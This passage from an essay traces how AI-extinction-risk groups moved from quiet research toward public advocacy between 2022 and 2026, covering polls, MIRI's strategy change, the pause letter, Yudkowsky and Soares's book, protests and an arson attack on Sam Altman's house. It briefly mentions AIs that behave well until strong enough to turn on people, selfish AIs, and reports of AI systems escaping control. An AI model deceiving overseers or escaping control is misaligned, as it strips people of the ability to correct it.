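Pollsters have also asked the public about the 2023 extinction statement, which expresses the community's central claim that reducing the risk should be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a poll of 2,407 American adults, found that 59 per cent agreed with it. A YouGov poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023 put agreement at 70 per cent. The next year, agreement was about 40 per cent among 273 undergraduates at Harvard, where the community hoped to recruit, according to Kestin and Soares.

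People were less worried about AI when they had to rank it against other dangers. In a poll by Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, only 4 per cent thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 per cent chose nuclear war. In the same poll, 48 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31 per cent expected more harm.

Public opinion of AI has since worsened. *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll of adults from March 2026. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, and of the subjects it asked about, only Iran and the Democratic Party rated worse than AI (Fortune, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported another question from that poll. Semafor reported the annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup, and the Annenberg Public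 Policy Center asked about the next ten years. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) gives the main figure on support for a pause. The bill, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also ban superintelligence.

| Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026 | 64%, 27%, 8% |
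| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? | Quinnipiac, in Bloomberg, March 2026 | 55% more harm, up 11 points in a year |
| Does AI do more harm than good? | Bentley-Gallup, in Semafor, 2026 | Nearly 40% more harm, up from 31% |
| Is your view of AI positive or negative? | NBC News, in Fortune, March 2026 | 26% positive, 46% negative |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its costs? | NBC News, in The Washington Times, March 2026 | 34% yes, 57% no |
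| What will AI's impact on the United States be over ten years? | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 18% positive, 42% negative, 32% equally both |
| Do you support the Sanders–Casar bill? | Common Dreams, September 2026 | 68% support |

The trend is clear, but it is uncertain how far it is connected with warnings about extinction. Nearly eight in ten people in the Bentley-Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, which could be reason enough to want AI to slow down. The figure for the Sanders–Casar bill also combines two demands, a pause and a ban on superintelligence, so it doesn't show how many voters would back either one alone. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners who treat 68 per cent as a mandate for a halt may find less support once the details are discussed.

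### From answers to action

The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, to find out how many think of AI without prompting. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in the latest round, in 2026. The Observatory doesn't think the 34 per cent means much by itself, because some participants answer carelessly, but it thinks a rise of ten points among 300 people is probably too large to be chance. It suspects the rise was due to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about AI systems that had escaped control.

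People can say AI is dangerous without acting on it. When Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement and the government summits on AI safety. They rose only in August 2025, after reports of teenagers who had killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots. The experiments measure what people say within minutes of reading something. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition as one outcome, but their main results concern opinions, and nobody has followed participants for a year to see who voted, donated or wrote to a senator.

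The experiments also can't settle the earlier argument over public outreach, because all but the 2018 test of arms-race articles took place after ChatGPT appeared. In the Annenberg survey, 67 per cent of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month, so warnings now reach many people who have seen it write a letter or explain a contract. This probably makes warnings easier to believe than they were in 2015. Using AI a lot doesn't necessarily make people relaxed about it. Seismic identified a group of avid users who worry much more than the average person about its risks, especially to their own jobs.

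## How organizations changed course from 2022, and who objected

Most of the groups that turned to the public did so before anyone had measured the effects of public messages. Some acted on a forecast, and others on how readers and officials had reacted to their earlier statements.

### Hendrycks, Yudkowsky and Grace in 2022

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety cut back his technical work during 2022 because he expected a flood of interest in AI. He based this expectation partly on anxious guests at a party and partly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam he had helped write that tests language models on subjects from law to physics. In the 2023 LessWrong thread *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, he explained that he had expected Google to see AI as a threat to its search engine once models scored well enough on the exam, which he thought would happen in 2023.

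Dan Hendrycks wrote for both the public and specialists. The contest for persuasive paragraphs had produced few good entries, but he used some of the ideas in his overview of catastrophic risks. For lay readers he explained how competition might favour selfish AIs. He said this story polled much better than one in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people, though he gave no figures. He also started a textbook, because he thought people could only become experts on extinction risk from AI by living in Berkeley. According to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, he predicted in 2021 that Elon Musk would return to AI in 2023. In July 2023 Musk founded xAI, which joined the race to develop AI, and made Hendrycks its safety adviser.

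MIRI was much more pessimistic. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that its new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. But Yudkowsky also wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later. If he was right, there was little point in persuading anyone, including voters and chief executives.

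Grace thought people in AI safety were giving up too easily. She published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, but she had been collecting objections in conversation for many months. People often told her that only an intellectual elite could follow the argument for AI risk, so the public and foreign governments were out of reach. Grace replied, under the heading "Convincing people doesn't seem that hard", that the median machine learning researcher already put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had persuaded a good many people, herself included, without a compelling, accessible account that took less than two hours to read. She guessed that the immovable sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles near the AI safety community, especially on Twitter, which would make them a poor guide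 to the wider public.

Some of this evidence is weak. People who will read about superintelligence for more than two hours are unusual, and MIRI had known since 2013 that such readers could become supporters. Grace's conversations with drivers and her therapist are anecdotes, and she said she was "pretty non-confident" about what they showed.

Grace made a stronger case about what campaigners could ask for. Most of the people who answered Zach Freitas-Groff in 2017 had thought there was nothing useful to demand, but she pointed out that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued the genetic manipulation of people, though they have no explicit agreement against it. If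 governments understood that an unaligned AI would probably kill their own citizens, she argued, each would have its own reason not to build one, just as people don't need a treaty to avoid eating sand. Her suggestions for spreading the message included television appearances, newspaper articles and science fiction.

Grace saw a role for quiet persuasion, and guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown. She said she could go either way on whether any near-term attempt to slow AI was a good idea. But she had openly proposed slowing AI, which people around her avoided discussing, and three months later a much larger group was asking for it.

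### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had kept journalists out of its Puerto Rico meeting in 2015, published an open letter. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, but none of the leading companies paused.

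Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In his *Time* essay of 29 March he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to enforce it, even by destroying a rogue data centre with an airstrike. He was now asking a general audience to support a treaty, a year after he had joked about dying with dignity.

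The attention started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. At the end of March one user urged people who knew the subject to accept every interview they could get, even if they had to be less precise. The user cited Pete Buttigieg, a small-town mayor who became nationally known by appearing on any programme that would have him. The user argued that most people knew nothing about AI safety, so they would not notice slight technical errors and would remember only that AI might kill everyone. One critic replied that publicity without accuracy was the opposite of what effective altruism stood for. Another thought extra attention was a drawback, and pointed out that people worried about AI had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even after ChatGPT, then, some members still feared garbled messages and a race. Two months later, the scientists whom the community had courted for years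 publicly backed its concerns in the one-sentence statement on extinction.

### MIRI reverses its 2013 decision

MIRI explained its change of course in a January 2024 strategy update by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. He wrote that MIRI had mostly spent its time on alignment research and on outreach to people who might do technical work, but would now give priority to policy and to communication with a broad audience. Its aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Until governments were ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

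Bourgon's reasons included both new hope and long-standing despair. The public and officials had been more receptive than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's essay was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and Bourgon had attended a Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Web traffic is weak evidence of persuasion, as it was when Muehlhauser counted visitors in 2013, though the Existential Risk Observatory's small test of the essay also found that it shifted readers' views. The Senate forum is better evidence, since Schumer's question did not come from MIRI.

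The despair was about research, because the programme MIRI began in 2017 and kept largely secret had "largely failed", as Soares wrote in 2020. GPT-4 then impressed some of the staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years, although one person said 52. Bourgon admitted that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but said every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. MIRI's case for outreach thus depended on its case against relying on alignment research. Someone who gave that research a fair chance of succeeding within ten years could accept all of Bourgon's facts and still prefer the old strategy.

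His colleague Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired to manage its research, did object, and MIRI printed her objection in a footnote. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but beyond that she thought MIRI was better at research than at communication. She wanted technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, that would convince government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at the AI companies, and she thought these were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation in the next one to three years. Her objection states the quiet approach well, and she wrote it after ChatGPT's release, knowing all of MIRI's reasons for leaving that approach. Her forecast about regulation has held up fairly well in the United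 States, where Congress had still passed no law regulating AI by October 2026, but the companies also kept competing.

Readers on LessWrong raised other worries. One estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the alignment problem, many of them with the same philosophical background, and thought that a few independent thinkers might still make sudden progress. This reader compared the existing researchers to the nineteenth-century physicists who searched for the ether for decades because they could not give up the idea of absolute rest. Another reader feared that if researchers made progress on alignment, or appeared to, people might ignore MIRI's other warnings because it had told everyone alignment was hopeless. A user called orthonormal answered that MIRI was right to say what it believed, and that if it proved wrong, people should trust its other views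 less. Someone replying from MIRI's side agreed, and added that MIRI made the claim because it was true and important to its conclusions, but did not rest its whole case on it.

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI (2024) named policymakers and their staff as its main audience, followed by their advisers, especially those with experience in national security, and then the general public. It included the public because elected officials want to please voters. MIRI did not expect to convince a large majority of AI experts and did not think it needed to. This reversed the earlier order, which put AI researchers first. MIRI also sought out the security officials whose interest in AGI others had feared, because it thought they were used to reasoning about risk.

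Several people had advised the communications manager to be more diplomatic and to build up credibility rather than risk it on strange claims. MIRI refused. It said that people at other organizations agreed with it in private but softened their language in public, so somebody ought to be candid. It thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. It also believed that only the full message would lead anyone to do something as drastic as halting AI development. MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice without others dismissing them, rather than shift it.

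The change had limits. MIRI would not organize protests, although some staff took part in them, and it wanted to find spokespeople other than Yudkowsky. But it came as close as any organization has to officially withdrawing the old advice when it asked its supporters to raise AI risk with friends and family and report what happened. It wrote that many people who knew about the risk had kept silent for years or had talked only to insiders.

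In reply to a donor's complaint, MIRI conceded that its public output under the new strategy was "quite small" in 2024, because its staff had spent much of the year hiring and working on longer projects. It had about $16 million in reserve, enough for two years, but did not know whether the donors who had funded mathematics in 2019 would now fund communication.

### The argument for speaking plainly

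Soares made the case for bluntness more personally in June 2025, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so someone who seems ashamed of thinking that AI could kill everyone teaches them that the belief is shameful. He described a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a bigger worry, that an AI might improve itself into a superintelligence and wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

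His main political example was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Soares had advised its authors to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. They chose milder language, the legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the authors, a friend of Soares, concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had seen the bill as ordinary regulation of a young industry, because its authors had asked for little more than annual safety reports. He wrote that such a modest request looked suspicious if they really expected everyone to die.

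He quoted Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, who had complained that regulation would help China or protect large companies. Neither had a vote in California, so their remarks are weak evidence of why the bill failed. Soares accepted that he and his friend could each fit the story to what they already believed, so it did not support either view.

He thought the response to his and Yudkowsky's forthcoming book was better evidence. Of seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the actor Stephen Fry also responded well. But most celebrities did not answer cold emails, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, though some officials praised the book privately. The people who endorsed the book thought it was worth reading, but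 did not necessarily agree that people should stop building AI. Soares's friend said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the friend's idea of what Washington would accept. The friend still was not sure that SB 1047 should have been blunter, since plain speaking that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

Other LessWrong users doubted that fear was holding speakers back. One thought it was a mistake to present a belief as obvious to people who did not find it obvious. But a moderator who chose the post for wider attention admitted to sometimes being too cautious and said other people's advice to be careful had contributed significantly.

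### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, that if any company builds a superintelligence with present methods, it will kill everyone. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller and appeared on the best-of-year lists of the *New Yorker* and the *Guardian*.

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to an encyclopedia article on the book, Stephen Marche compared it in the *New York Times* to a Scientology manual, while David Shariatmadari of the *Guardian* called it as clear as its conclusions were hard to swallow. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treated the truth of the book's central claim as the only question that mattered. Commentators used to worse coverage were pleased with some of the news reporting. Zvi,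 for example, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, judged a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky fair, mostly accurate and in good faith.

Some of the disappointment with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came from people who already took the risk seriously. A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods are likely to fail, and did not find one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, also found less evidence in the book than its title led them to expect. Kraus thought the argument depended on unsettled questions.

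Another forum user complained that the community had thrown away its best chance. The title was the kind of sentence that gets people's attention, the user wrote, but members had answered it with caveats and complicated scenarios until the public concluded that the subject was too difficult and probably not so worrying. This user wanted them to frighten people first and add the details later. Vaughan's fidelity model implies that this order would cause trouble. The members who hedged may also have disagreed with the book, since many people in the field think extinction is possible but not nearly certain.

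Soares had hoped that by the end of 2025 politicians and journalists would be taking the danger of extinction seriously. The clearest political response came in 2026. In February, he and Yudkowsky hosted Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and by September Sanders and Greg Casar had put forward their bill for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. But Sanders had been fighting billionaires for decades before he met either of them, so he might have taken up the cause anyway.

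### "Crying wolf"

Some people who shared MIRI's worry thought that the publicity of 2023 had succeeded too early. In the middle of that year, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty, but that the news was giving lay colleagues the impression that it was close. The contributor imagined 2028 with many useful AI products, some ordinary harms and no extinction. People would remember 2023 as a silly episode, much as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that warned of economic collapse. Politicians who had spoken up would feel foolish just as the most dangerous period was starting and their help was needed most.

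The contributor did not think it had been wrong to speak out, but suggested that speakers admit nobody knows when the danger will arrive and explain that some decisions cannot wait even if it is decades off. The contributor also advised against quarrels with researchers who study present harms such as bias, because those researchers were likely to look right in five years. Finally, the contributor warned against assuming that the argument was over, since most AI researchers probably still disagreed with the speakers.

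Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so the warnings would look more reasonable by 2033. The contributor called this a strong counter-argument, but another user thought it misjudged how politics works. If AI proved useful and the disaster had not come by then, people would say that the "doomers" had tried to stop something wonderful, and they would be right about what had happened so far but wrong about the future.

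The fear was reasonable, and Yudkowsky's own career has a precedent for it. He once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", as The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) noted. The reviewer added that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". So far the backlash has not come. The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to name possible causes of extinction, and the share who mention AI has risen in every round since 2023. The public's view of AI has also become worse. However, the forecast was for 2028, and a few quiet years could still cause a backlash.

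### In defence of the quiet years

Some objectors think the old approach worked. Others in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* agreed with the commenter who credited twenty years of groundwork for the 2023 breakthrough. One called the community's success astounding for a group of "contrarian weirdos", and noted that the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the American military, had once worked for the Future of Humanity Institute.

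The most detailed account came from a commenter who had spent about a year and a half in Washington. The commenter knew ten to twenty people there whose main aim was better AI policy and had met perhaps a hundred, most of whom had started before 2022. They had ordinary jobs at think tanks or in government and seldom posted on LessWrong. The commenter credited them with some direct successes in restricting China's access to advanced chips, which could make it easier for the United States to regulate AI. They tended to put the chance of extinction between 0.5 and 10 per cent, much lower than many people on LessWrong did, so they cared more about policies that would also be useful if nobody died.

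This is evidence that quiet work placed people where they could influence decisions. It is less clear whether those decisions made anyone safer. Chip controls slow a rival, but they also suit officials who want the United States to build AGI first.

One commenter was glad that the community had written so little for a general audience. In this commenter's experience, most people accept a simple argument that very capable AI could be dangerous. The commenter thought LessWrong's writers would have made that argument harder to defend by bringing in their unusual theories about decisions and consciousness.

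Rohin Shah thought his own private advice to decision-makers had gone well, but he warned that outsiders would see little evidence of it. Such advice may have prevented serious mistakes without outsiders knowing. Secrecy would also hide advice that achieved nothing, so donors and critics have to rely on the advisers' own accounts.

### Insularity, violence and a slowdown

By 2026 critics were complaining that the field still talked mainly to itself. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's biggest mistakes, mainly that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said the community had put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals and too little into its public image. He argued that outsiders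 could not easily tell people trying to save the world from people seeking power, because both behaved the same way. Daniel Filan of the research group METR asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies all had founders who were extremely worried about climate change.

Readers of an earlier Transformer article by Celia Ford, which made a similar charge about research, thought it was a few years out of date. They pointed out that one training organization now advertised on LinkedIn, that the British government's AI safety institute was bringing in academics, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had written their book for the public. Another reader replied that these projects still spread the field's way of thinking without translating it for outsiders. That reader would rather talk about a teenager who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot than about extinction in 2100.

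The crowds remained small. In March 2026 a protest outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, where Soares spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One demand was that each company commit to pausing if all the others did. That position is sensible for a chief executive who fears losing a race, but it makes an awkward protest slogan.

Early on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He reportedly carried a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over two years in the public chat group of PauseAI, a campaign against advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Within two days police also arrested two people for shooting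 at the house, but they had no reported connection with the 20-year-old.

A commenter in the 2023 LessWrong thread had feared something like this, writing that if thirty million Americans decided AI mattered more than anything else, tens of thousands of them would be too unpredictable. One suspect is not enough to show that warnings about extinction lead to violence. The *Transformer* article notes that decades of grave warnings about the climate have produced little violence against oil executives, and suggests that a political movement gives angry people a better alternative to violence. It also reports that many strangers online cheered the attack. Much of the sympathy seems to have come from anger at powerful billionaires, which people can feel without any interest in AI safety.

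The Center for AI Safety had already learned how hard it is to control what campaigners say. It hired John Sherman, a Baltimore television producer drawn to AI risk by Yudkowsky's *Time* essay, as its director of public engagement. The center parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the labs shut.

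People inside the AI companies have also begun to call publicly for restraint. In 2022 Scott Alexander worried that pressing for a slowdown would lose the community its friends at these companies, but in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one himself. Critics had reason to be wary. Earlier that year, one LessWrong user had complained that Amodei argued for racing against China sooner and more loudly than any other AI executive. Still, it is harder to call a slowdown an attack on AI researchers when one of their best-known employers supports it.

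### Always wrong, or wrong since 2022

Many people who now favour outreach do not think the quiet approach was a mistake from the beginning. MIRI's leaders have never called it one. Bourgon wrote that recent developments had changed their minds, above all the public's response to warnings and the disappointing pace of research, and he did not apologize for the 2013 decision. A commenter on *What just happened?* went further and defended MIRI's old plan as one that "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand how intelligent agents work, so MIRI had not built anything dangerous by the time the plan failed.

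Several participants in the 2023 thread also thought the time to change course had come only recently. Ras1513, who started the thread, complained about the lack of preparation but not about the years of silence. Another participant said that until ChatGPT, it was unclear that AI would matter to ordinary people or regulators well before AGI arrived. On this view, the community was late by months or a few years.

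The case that silence was always a mistake relies on evidence from before ChatGPT. Grace had no trouble discussing AI risk with drivers before the pandemic, and one American in eight already expected the worst possible outcome from advanced AI in the 2018 survey. If people were that willing to listen, the community could have started looking for allies years earlier. Alex McCoy of Humans First makes the argument on political grounds. He thinks the industry will always have more money and influence than its critics, so the critics needed the support of workers, parents and other organized groups from the start, and such alliances take years to build.

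Soares does not clearly belong to either group. He thinks timid communication has probably done harm so far, particularly in Washington, but he began the book only after private meetings with officials convinced him the time was right.

In the 2023 argument over press coverage, one Effective Altruism Forum user thought the community's past communications, including *Superintelligence*, had done a lot of harm by encouraging people to build AI. The user was more hopeful about telling the general public, because they were not going to start AI labs.
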